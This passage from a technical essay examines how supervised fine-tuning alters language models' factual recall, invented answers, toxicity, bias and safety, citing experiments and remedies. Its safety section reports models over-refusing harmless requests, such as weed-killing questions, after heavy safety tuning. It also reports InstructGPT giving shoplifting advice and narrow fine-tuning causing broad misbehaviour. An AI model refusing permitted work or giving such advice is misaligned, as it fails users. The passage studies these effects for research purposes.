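Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\bar u_j$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probability the model currently gives each answer. The step raises the score of the demonstrated answer and lowers the scores of the answers to which the model had given high probability. This is called a rank-one update because it changes the output along a single direction in the space of answers, by an amount that depends only on the key's component along a single direction in the space of keys.

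The update also changes the scores for an old subject $x_h$ that was not in the training data. The score of answer $y$ for that subject changes by

$$u_y^\top\,\Delta W\,k_{x_h} = \eta\;u_y^\top(u_{a_j} - \bar u_j)\;\times\;k_{x_j}^\top k_{x_h}.$$

The factor before the multiplication sign depends only on the new fact and the answer $y$, and the factor after it is the overlap between the new key and the old one. For a given new fact, the disturbance to each old fact is therefore proportional to the overlap of their keys.

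As an example with invented numbers, suppose the answer vectors are $(1, 0)$ for Italy and $(0, 1)$ for Greece, and the memory stores one fact, that Milan is in Italy. If Milan's key is $(1, 0)$, Milan scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece.

Bergadena's key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, has an overlap of 0.8 with Milan's. Before training, Bergadena scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece, which gives Italy a probability of 69%. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" with $\eta = 1$ lowers Bergadena's score for Italy by 0.69 and raises its score for Greece by the same amount. Milan's scores change by 0.8 times as much, or 0.55. They are now 0.45 for Italy and 0.55 for Greece, so the model puts Milan in Greece.

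Suppose the new place has a random identifier instead, with the key $(0.1, 0.995)$. The starting probability of Italy is 52%, and the same step changes the identifier's scores by 0.52. Milan's scores change by a tenth as much, to 0.95 for Italy and 0.05 for Greece, so the model still places Milan in Italy.

With many new facts, the pushes go towards different countries and partly cancel, as steps in random directions do. Their typical size then depends on $S_h$, the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

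$$P(x_h \text{ forgotten}) \approx g\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\;m_h}{\eta\,\sqrt{S_h}}\right).$$

In this formula, $m_h$ is the margin by which the right answer led its closest rival before fine-tuning, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $g$ is a decreasing function. A hundred new facts with an overlap of 0.8 give $S_h = 64$. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take 6,400 facts to reach the same total. Less reliably known facts may have been damaged more because their margins were smaller, so a smaller change was enough to overturn them.

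The formula predicts which conditions should cause more forgetting, not how many facts a model will lose. Its derivation assumes that the keys stay fixed, although the researchers found that they move. It also assumes that every new fact has a different answer and that none of these answers is also the answer to a held-out question, but the experiments reused the same countries.

If the similarities in the table are used to measure overlap, the formula can even get the order of forgetting wrong. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places give at most 10,000, because no squared similarity is greater than 1. By the formula, the identifiers should have caused more forgetting, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the places. Perhaps much of the 0.45 comes from a component that all the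 keys share. The new places were spread evenly over the countries, so pushes along that component would largely cancel, and only the more specific overlap would do damage.

### Damage that follows the wording of a question

The wording around the names in a question also matters. For *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on short biographies of 2,000 of them and left the other 1,000 unknown to the model. They drew known facts for fine-tuning from half of the 2,000 and test questions from the other half.

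The baseline model was fine-tuned for three epochs on known facts of all four types. For each of four other models, the researchers replaced the known facts of one type with facts about the unknown people. Average accuracy on that type of question fell from 54% to 25%, although the test questions were about people whose biographies the model had trained on. Accuracy on the other three types fell by only about 1.5 points on average. This loss was small partly because the training data still included known facts of those types.

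Accuracy on real-world questions from EntityQuestions fell from 19.9% to 16.4%. This drop is hard to interpret because the baseline was low, even though Dang and colleagues chose facts in the two best-known categories.

Accuracy declined slowly at first when the researchers replaced some known facts of one type with unknown ones and kept the rest. When they deleted the remaining known facts of that type, accuracy fell sharply even with few unknown facts. But the deletion also gave the model less practice with that type of question, so unfamiliarity may not account for the whole difference.

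Researchers rewrote a set of reasoning questions to test whether shared wording or shared meaning spreads the damage from one task to another. One original question was whether a person's birth year is an odd number. Changing "odd" to "even" alters the meaning but keeps almost all the words. Another version keeps the meaning but changes the wording to whether the year of birth can "be classified under the category of odd values". Training on unknown facts with the original wording lowered accuracy by 25.6% on the original questions. The loss was 16.6% on questions with similar words and a different meaning, but only 6.7% on questions with the same meaning and different words.

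Dang and colleagues trace this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. As the share of unknown facts in training grew, the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell. When it began its answer, it gave less weight to the person's name and relied more on the surrounding words, which are the same for everyone. If a model gives little weight to the name in "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", the other words indicate little more than that the answer should be a subject.

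They tested this by adding a penalty for changes in the output of the attention layers. With the penalty, accuracy fell less on both the affected type of question and the real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further than it had without the penalty, so something other than restored attention must have improved accuracy there. The main experiments used small models and artificial biographies, though the researchers repeated key tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters and on real facts.

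These results complicate the memory model. All the invented people had the same style of name, so their names should overlap about equally for every type of question, but the damage was concentrated in one type. Overlap could explain this only if a key represented the question as well as its subject.

### Erased facts and facts that are harder to recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may still have the fact stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. They count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it in a context like the one where it probably first appeared, such as the preceding text of a Wikipedia article. They count it as known only if the model can answer four differently phrased questions about it, two of which ask about it in reverse. For example, a model might correctly say where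 Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. With extended reasoning, models designed for it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't encoded. The study shows that a model can store a great deal that it fails to produce when asked. It didn't compare models before and after SFT, so it can't show that fine-tuning caused the failures.

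Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 fictional people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

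To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained copies of the network on questions about half of the original people. They then tested each copy on the other half, whose facts it could not have relearned from the retraining. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the copy taken after 150 steps, and to 96% for the one taken at the end. Almost all of the old facts had survived, but the network had mostly lost the ability to use them in its answers.

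Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how a network can hide facts in this way. In one experiment, recall of a group of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while the network still trained only on new facts, and then slowly declined. They reproduced this in a small associative memory whose keys all shared a component. When the new answers came from one region of the vocabulary, training moved all the old representations in the same direction. This shift hid old facts whose answers lay elsewhere but preserved the differences between their representations, so the facts became available again when it reversed. Changes specific to individual facts built up more slowly and did lasting damage.

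The effect that dominated depended on where the new answers lay. When Palit and colleagues drew them from the whole vocabulary, the model forgot steadily, without a sudden collapse and recovery. This supports the suggestion that pushes along a shared component can cancel each other out.

Kaplan and colleagues measured losses that look more like the lasting kind. They spread the new places evenly over the countries, and accuracy on their main test fell as the model learned the unknown facts and did not recover. The representations of held-out cities also moved relative to one another instead of shifting together. By contrast, most of the fall in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues came in the first 150 steps, before the network had learned much about the new people.

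Still, Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts in their experiments may be recoverable. Dang and colleagues found a hint of this when they trained a model on unknown facts and then on a small set of known ones. Accuracy on other known facts improved substantially, even for types of fact that the final set left out. The final examples can't have retaught those facts, so the network must still have held many of them.

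The distinction between hidden and erased facts matters to a developer repairing a model, because hidden facts are easier to restore. It doesn't change a quantilizer's cost bound, which depends on how often the base distribution produces a false answer, whatever the reason.

### Whether forgetting replaces guessing as an explanation

The identifier experiment is strong evidence against one version of the guessing view, in which SFT teaches a model to answer everything regardless of what it knows and so makes it worse at facts it does know. It is weaker evidence against a version in which the model learns to guess only when a name looks like those in its training data. A model might learn this, since Kang and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned model can behave differently on familiar and unfamiliar questions. Few real cities have names like "Loc_fcfb46ee", so learning to guess about identifiers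 would not affect answers about Milan, but learning to guess about names like Bergadena might. This habit would also do more damage the more closely the new names resembled familiar ones.

The movement of the cities' representations favours interference, but it isn't conclusive, because a selective habit might move them too. The memory model has the advantage of specifying how the damage spreads, whereas the guessing view fits the same results only with an added assumption about similarity.

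A larger gap is that the experiment measured forgotten facts but not invented answers, so low forgetting is no evidence that a model has stopped inventing answers. The model that learned a million identifiers lost almost none of its real places, but it might well name a country if asked about an identifier that wasn't in the training data, because its training examples always named one. If it made the kind of blind guess Kang and colleagues describe, it would choose roughly evenly among the countries in the data.

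Interference doesn't easily explain why learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy, though by less, on the seven relations that Gekhman and colleagues kept out of training. Kaplan and colleagues used one relation in their synthetic experiments, and in their earlier experiments they tested the same four relations they had trained on, so their results don't show how far interference spreads. Overlap could still explain the transfer if questions about different relations share enough wording, as Dang and colleagues' rewritten questions suggest. But a general habit of guessing could also explain the smaller drop, since it would carry over only in part. Researchers could test the overlap explanation by measuring in the pretrained model how similar each held-out relation is to the training questions. If interference is responsible, the most similar relations should lose the most accuracy.

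A cleaner experiment would vary similarity and guessing independently. One group of models would learn about places with name-like labels, and another about places labelled with identifiers. Within each group, some models would train on one fixed country for each place, some on a country chosen afresh in every epoch, and some on "I don't know". Changing the country every epoch would give the model nothing to memorise but still reward it for naming a country.

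To measure both failures, researchers would then need to test the model on real places it used to know, and ask it about unseen places and identifiers while explicitly allowing it to decline. If guessing causes invented answers, such answers should become more common after training on countries, whether fixed or changing, and less common after training on "I don't know". If interference causes forgetting, the fixed countries should cause the most forgetting, and only when the names resemble real ones. Under the memory model, training on "Bergadena: I don't know" should also push Milan towards "I don't know", so models that learn to refuse should start to refuse questions about real cities that they can answer. Brief retraining on other known places would show how many of the forgotten facts had survived.

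Both accounts can be true, as Kaplan and colleagues say of the explanations they compare. The evidence favors interference as the explanation for forgotten facts and imitation as the explanation for what a model does when it never knew the answer. Preventing a model from forgetting could therefore leave it inventing answers as often as before.

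## The view that fine-tuning lowers harm overall

There is a reasonable case that an ordinary instruction-tuned model does less harm than the pretrained model it came from. Pretrained models already state falsehoods, repeat myths and write toxic text. The experiments on new facts show that some training examples make a model less accurate, but they don't show that fine-tuning increases harm overall. If SFT removes more harm than it adds, a developer could accept the side effects or reduce them with better data.

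For a quantilizer, the improvement has to hold for each harm separately, and it has to come from SFT, not from later training.

### What changed between GPT-3 and InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues published separate scores for GPT-3, an instruction-tuned model, and two models that were also trained with reinforcement learning. One of those two, InstructGPT, continued to train on pretraining text during reinforcement learning to preserve its earlier skills. The scores below are for the largest versions, which have 175 billion parameters.

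| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | Reinforcement learning | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 28% | 52% | 76% | 71% |
| True and informative answers | 25% | 27% | 75% | 69% |
| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Entropy on gender pairs | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
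| Entropy on stereotype pairs | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

The first two rows come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common myths, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. SFT cut the share of false answers from 72% to 49%, but the share that were both true and informative barely moved. Nearly all the gain came from replies that avoided a falsehood without answering the question. Such replies don't help the user much, but they count in full towards a bound on false claims. When the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, the instruction-tuned model gave false answers to 15% of the questions, against 56% for GPT-3.

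This seems to conflict with the claim that imitation teaches a model to guess, since imitation appears to have made the model more reticent here. But that claim concerns facts the model never learned, whereas a model that repeats a myth has probably met it many times in its training text. Some of the TruthfulQA questions were also picked to make GPT-3 answer wrongly, which lowers its baseline. The gain also depended on model size. In the smallest models, with 1.3 billion parameters, SFT raised the share of true answers only from 31% to 32%.

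In the toxicity test, the models continued 5,000 text openings, many of them already offensive, and an automatic scorer rated the results. SFT lowered the average score by about 9% with no instruction and by 15% when the prompt asked for respectful language. Human raters agreed that the instruction-tuned model was the least toxic of the group. But they also liked its continuations least and thought these followed worst from the openings, so Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model was producing very short or degenerate text. Even if the whole reduction is real, 9% is small next to the factor of $1/q$ in the cost bound, since lowering $q$ from 0.1 to 0.091 would cancel it.

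The row for offensive instructions shows why the separate scores are useful. When a prompt demanded biased and offensive language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, but the instruction-tuned model was slightly less toxic, so InstructGPT's obedience to such prompts did not come from SFT alone.

The bias tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic who has finished a repair is "he" or "she". Entropy measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the two sentences. An even split scores 1 bit, and lower scores mean a stronger preference. For a single pair, GPT-3's score of 0.735 would correspond to a split of about 79 to 21, and the instruction-tuned model's 0.503 to about 89 to 11. By this measure SFT made the model considerably more biased. InstructGPT's score is almost the same as GPT-3's, so comparing only those two would not reveal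 the change. Ouyang and colleagues caution that the fine-tuned models may simply be more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices follow a stereotype.

InstructGPT's return to GPT-3's level doesn't prove that reinforcement learning undid the damage. The instruction-tuned model in the table had 16 epochs of SFT, while the models with reinforcement learning started from a different version, which had two epochs with some pretraining text mixed in. The comparison between GPT-3 and the instruction-tuned model is cleaner, although human rankings had some influence there too, because OpenAI chose which version to keep using a reward model trained on those rankings.

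### Invented details in tasks with a source text

Contractors also checked answers for made-up information and found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's. InstructGPT's figure reflects both SFT and reinforcement learning. A chart in the OpenAI paper, which Schulman co-wrote, separates the two effects. It shows that the model trained with SFT alone hallucinates less than GPT-3 and less than either model with reinforcement learning. The commenter on Goldberg's essay who cited InstructGPT against Schulman's argument was relying on this chart.

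Another commenter replied that the chart pools models of three sizes, and that the instruction-tuned model hallucinates less than InstructGPT only at the largest size, by a smaller margin than InstructGPT's lead in following instructions. That is a fair defence of reinforcement learning, but the commenter didn't dispute the other half of the objection, that SFT lowered the hallucination rate below GPT-3's.

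A better answer to the objection is that the contractors measured a different failure. They looked for made-up information only in tasks where the prompt supplies the facts, such as summarising an article or answering questions about a passage. Goldberg had explicitly excluded these tasks from his argument. The measure also counts any detail that is not in the source, so a true addition to a summary would count as a hallucination, which it would not under the definition used here.

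These tasks (summarization, extraction and questions about a supplied text) also made up only a small share of a sample of customers' prompts, at less than 9%, while questions without a supplied text made up over 12%.

SFT had mixed effects on accuracy even when the model had a source text. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage can't answer, the score without worked examples fell from 64.3 to 57.7. On QuAC, which asks a series of connected questions about a passage, it rose from 42.6 to 45.2. InstructGPT's results are good evidence that SFT can make a model add fewer details that aren't in the source text, but they don't show whether it invents fewer facts, such as birthdays, when it has no source text.

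### Falsehoods that start in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues claim that invented answers begin in pretraining. Those who think fine-tuning lowers harm overall can cite the proof behind this claim, which compares generating a valid response with judging whether a response is valid.

Let $V$ be the set of valid responses, $E$ the set of plausible errors, $p$ the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ the model's distribution. Now set the model a test. Half the items are valid responses drawn from $p$, and half are errors drawn evenly from $E$. The model counts as judging an item valid if it gives that item a probability above $1/|E|$. Write $A$ for the set of responses above this threshold and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ for the share of items the model misjudges. The probability that the model generates an error then satisfies

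$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|.$$

To see why, split the misjudged items into valid responses below the threshold and errors above it:

$$2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} = p(V \setminus A) + \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}.$$

The model assigns every error above the threshold a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so the last term is at most $\hat p(E \cap A)$. Because the training text contains only valid responses, the term before it equals $1 - p(A)$, which is at most $1 - \hat p(A) + \delta$. The quantity $1 - \hat p(A)$ is the total probability the model assigns to responses below the threshold. The valid responses among them have a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, or $|V|/|E|$ in total, and the rest are errors. The probabilities of the errors above and below the threshold add up to $\text{err}$, and rearranging gives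 the bound.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as invalid. It misclassifies all the valid items, which make up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{test}} = 1/2$. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The lower bound on the error rate is then 99.7%, and the true rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

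The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of calibration, and pretraining tends to keep it small because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down. A model that always said "I don't know" would never state a false birthday, but if its training text always gave a date, its $\delta$ would be 1 and the bound would no longer imply any errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable for pretrained models that fit their text, but not for language models in general. Their proof extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, which didn't cover prompts or refusals.

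A researcher therefore can't attribute an invented birthday to SFT without testing the pretrained model too. SFT could still contribute, because it minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, and the version of the bound with prompts applies to any distribution of error-free responses, including contractors' answers. How many errors the bound implies depends on how often those answers are refusals, so the argument doesn't establish whether SFT raises or lowers the rate of invented answers. SFT should raise that rate if refusals are less common in its demonstrations than in the answers the model would give from pretraining alone, and lower it if they are more common.

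Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors survive later training partly because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from saying "I don't know", so guessing never lowers its expected score. Of ten benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

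Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model whose chance of being right is $c$ then expects

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, and a model that is 60% sure expects to lose three points by answering. At a threshold of 0.5, the same model expects to gain 0.2.

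The explanation is plausible, but Kalai and colleagues support it with a proof about expected scores and a survey of benchmarks. They did not test it by changing the grading and retraining a model. The explanation also concerns developers' choices around training, since benchmark scores are not part of the SFT loss. The scores can still affect SFT if a developer uses them to select data or to decide which version of a model to keep.

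### Dangerous requests

Some harm comes from a model doing what its user wants. Ouyang and colleagues asked two models how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 continued with a list of similar questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how often this happens, and InstructGPT had been trained with reinforcement learning as well as SFT. But its answer followed from OpenAI's instructions to its contractors, who were told to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced the training data.

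Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, studied the problem with SFT alone. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 20,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then read 50 of its answers to malicious instructions and judged 44 unsafe. That rate is too high for a bound on the harm to be informative.

They then trained other copies with between 100 and 2,000 extra examples, each pairing a dangerous request with a safe response from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B gave similar results. The extra examples reduced the model's general ability only slightly. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% without them and 77.1% with 2,000.

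This is the favourable view's best evidence that developers can fix SFT's side effects with better data. The models differed only in their SFT examples, so later training can't explain the improvement. The safety examples also had some effect beyond the requests they covered, making the model more likely to reject dangerous everyday advice from a separate dataset, such as pushing a potato into a car's exhaust pipe to reduce pollution.

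But the protection depended on wording. Safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", protected the model less well against malicious instructions than examples phrased as instructions. The model without safety examples gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but argued for the same claim when told to. Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests and expected skilled attackers to still get around the refusals.

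Too many safety examples also made the model refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 such examples, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as questions about killing weeds. Whether this is a harm depends on the use. Needlessly refusing a question about weeds wastes a little of the user's time, but refusing one about a medical emergency could be dangerous.

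All these comparisons are between fine-tuned models, so the 44 unsafe answers don't show how much SFT raised the rate above that of the pretrained LLaMA. SFT probably did raise it, if LLaMA tended to continue such requests with lists of questions, as GPT-3 did. But comparing the raw rates would unfairly favor the pretrained model, whose output was often safe only because it was useless. A quantilizer with a proxy for helpfulness would discard the lists of questions and select the rare continuations that gave advice. A fair test would apply this selection to both models, using the value of $q$ each needs to be useful, and score the outputs that remain.

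### Broad misbehaviour from narrow data

The influence of SFT examples on requests they don't cover can also do harm. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on a wide range of other questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but worse on some questions than on others.

They could partly predict, from the model's internal activity before the narrow training, which questions would bring out the worst answers afterwards. This suggests that the model's state before that training helps determine where the damage appears. They also varied the training schedule, but found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

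Zhang and colleagues examined models before and after the narrow training, so later preference training can't account for the change. However, they chose narrow data to produce the effect, and some of their models had already had instruction training. Their results show that fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour, but not that ordinary instruction data usually does. The possibility still matters for a safety bound, because a developer who checks only the subject of the training data could miss the harm.

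Fine-tuning on harmless data might also weaken refusals that a model has already learned. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained only on general instructions complied with most malicious ones. They didn't test whether such training weakens earlier refusals, since they mixed the safety examples with the general instructions from the start. A developer who adapts a released chat model would need to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

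### Biased decisions

SFT may also affect how a model makes choices. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested language models for three well-known human biases. In the decoy effect, adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. The other two are the certainty effect, a tendency to give extra weight to guaranteed outcomes, and belief bias, a tendency to accept a faulty argument because its conclusion is believable.

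The study found stronger biases in tuned models, including Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their results can't isolate the effect of SFT. Flan-T5 gives clearer evidence because its developers trained the pretrained model T5 on instructions and answers without reinforcement learning.

A later study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), tested how much pretraining, fine-tuning data and chance variation between training runs each affect a model's biases. It compared models by their pattern of scores across a range of biases. Pretraining was the main cause, since models that shared it had more similar patterns than models fine-tuned on the same instructions. Chance made only a small difference.

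The two findings are compatible, because pretraining could determine which biases a model is prone to while SFT strengthens some of them. Similar profiles show where a pattern came from, but not whether fine-tuning raised its overall level, and the bound on fine-tuning's harm depends on that level. The later study suggests that starting from a different pretrained model may reduce these biases more than replacing the instruction data.

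## Whether ordinary instruction data does this, and what prevents it

Most of the evidence that teaching a model new facts damages its knowledge of old ones comes from models trained on thousands of short trivia questions. Ordinary instruction data mixes facts with advice, stories, code and summaries, and nobody chooses the facts for being unknown to the model. Experiments from 2026 found similar but less damage with this kind of data, and several ways to prevent much of it. It is harder to tell whether ordinary SFT leaves a model less truthful than the pretrained model, or only less truthful than better training would have made it.

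### Known facts during instruction training

Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B for five epochs on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. The facts in Alpaca are scattered through longer answers, so they used a larger model to find them and turn them into short questions. They tested Qwen on 229 of these questions, all of which the pretrained model had answered correctly every time when the prompt included worked examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under standard SFT and under two remedies.

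| Training | Start | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 82.1 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 86.9 | 80.3 | 79.5 |
| Self-distillation | 82.1 | 81.7 | 83.4 | 84.7 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Attention layers only | 81.7 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 84.7 | 86.0 |

Standard SFT first raised accuracy, probably by teaching the model how to answer this type of question. Accuracy then fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below where it began. The net loss is about six questions and could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points. The fall from the peak is about 17 questions and less likely to be chance, although measuring from the highest of several scores exaggerates it a little.

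The pretrained model's starting score of 82% may also make SFT look better than it is. The model had answered all these questions correctly when the prompt included worked examples, so the 82% presumably comes from a prompt without them. With worked examples, the pretrained model might beat every fine-tuned version here. But that comparison would also be unfair, because the researchers selected questions that the model had answered correctly with that kind of prompt.

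A developer could have avoided the loss by stopping after the third epoch. Early stopping also worked in the trivia experiments, but the developer has to know when to stop. Kaplan and colleagues compared helpfulness at the fourth epoch because the answers were most helpful then, but accuracy on known facts had already dropped to 80.3%. A developer who monitors only helpfulness could choose the same epoch without noticing the loss of accuracy.

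### Protecting stored facts

One of the two remedies is to freeze some of the network's parameters, leaving them unchanged during training. Each layer of these models has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained one part while freezing the other, using their earlier mixture of 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown trivia facts.

A model with only its feed-forward parts trained learned 94% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on held-out known facts fell to 78%, the same as with standard SFT. A model with only its attention parts trained learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% of the held-out ones. Training smaller pieces of the feed-forward parts gave results in between. One such model learned 24% of the unknown facts and scored 88% on the held-out ones, and another learned 9% and scored 92%. Freezing parts of the model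 therefore seems to protect old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones.

That suits a developer who wants to teach a model a format or a style. On Alpaca, a judge model preferred the attention-only model's answers to the reference answers 47% of the time, slightly less than the 51% for standard SFT and more than the 39% for the pretrained model. Larger models may need more of their parameters frozen. Kaplan and colleagues report that in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, so they had to train only one component of attention.

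Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts as well. The developer first trains the model briefly, so that it learns the format, and saves a copy called the teacher. Training then continues with an extra term in the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{distill}}(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = \frac{\tau^2}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}_{\text{teacher},t}\,\big\|\,p^{(\tau)}_{\theta,t}\big).$$

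$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss. The KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and it is zero when they match. The second formula averages it over the $T$ tokens of an example, and training then averages over examples. The temperature $\tau$ sharpens both sets of probabilities when it is below 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kaplan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

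To see how the model can still learn, suppose that the teacher guesses Bergadena is in Italy with a probability of 50%, Greece 30% and Spain 20%, and that the training answer is Greece. Ordinary SFT keeps pushing Greece towards 100%. With $\lambda = 1$ and, for simplicity, $\tau = 1$, the combined loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and the training answer:

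$$p(\text{Greece}) = \frac{1 + 0.3}{2} = 65\%, \qquad p(\text{Italy}) = \frac{0.5}{2} = 25\%, \qquad p(\text{Spain}) = \frac{0.2}{2} = 10\%.$$

The model now answers "Greece", but training stops reinforcing that answer much sooner, so it affects what the model says about Milan less. In the trivia experiment, accuracy on held-out facts was 91% with self-distillation instead of 78%, and the model still learned 93% of the unknown facts.

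Penalising changes to the network's weights works less well. Among other methods, Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA, a penalty on the squared distance from an earlier copy of the weights, and the same penalty weighted by each parameter's estimated importance. At their best settings, these left accuracy on held-out facts between 80% and 83%. Strengthening the importance-weighted penalty raised accuracy to 87%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts.

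The associative-memory model suggests why. In that model, the size of the weight change from one new fact is

$$\|\Delta W\| = \eta\,\|u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\|\,\|k_{x_j}\|,$$

which doesn't depend on the key of any old fact. In the earlier worked example, learning about Bergadena changed the weights by only about a third more than learning about a random identifier, but it changed Milan's scores more than ten times as much. A penalty on weights treats these updates as almost equally bad. Self-distillation instead limits changes in the scores of competing answers, which is where interference turns a right answer into a wrong one.

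A further test supports this explanation. Applying the self-distillation penalty to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced forgetting from about 10 points to 3, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

### Rewriting answers to fit the model's knowledge

These remedies preserve facts the model already has, but their tests don't measure whether it invents answers to questions it could never answer. Becker and colleagues addressed that problem more directly by changing the training answers. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model, and 3,468 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced set of conversations.

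The Recall Rewrite method uses GPT-5-mini to split each training answer into separate claims, about 18 on average, and to identify those that depend on stored knowledge. GPT-5-mini writes five questions for each of these claims, and the pretrained model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. GPT-5-mini then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

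One Open Assistant answer correctly gave dark matter's share of the matter in the universe as about 85%. The pretrained model gave 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method removed the claim. Another answer correctly identified a lyric from the Beatles' "Dear Prudence". The model attributed it to U2 in all ten attempts, so the method replaced the whole answer with a refusal.

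About 21% of the knowledge-dependent claims failed the test. Ordinary instruction data therefore contains many claims that this model can't reliably recall, although the test overstates the number somewhat. For nearly a fifth of the claims the method removed, no answer contradicted the claim, but too few supported it. In one case the questions asked for both a city and a year, and the method removed a claim about the year because the model had named the wrong city.

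To test whether unknown claims cause false answers, Becker and colleagues trained three models on the same prompts. Each training set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and the sets differed only in which knowledge-dependent claims stayed in the answers. Each model then wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automated checker compared every claim with Wikipedia. The researchers also used WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 subjects in fields such as computing and geography. About half of these subjects have no Wikipedia page.

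| Known share of knowledge-dependent claims in training | Biography claims supported | Biographies refused | Supported biography claims | WildHalu claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 2,679 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 4,268 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 3,680 | 79.0% |

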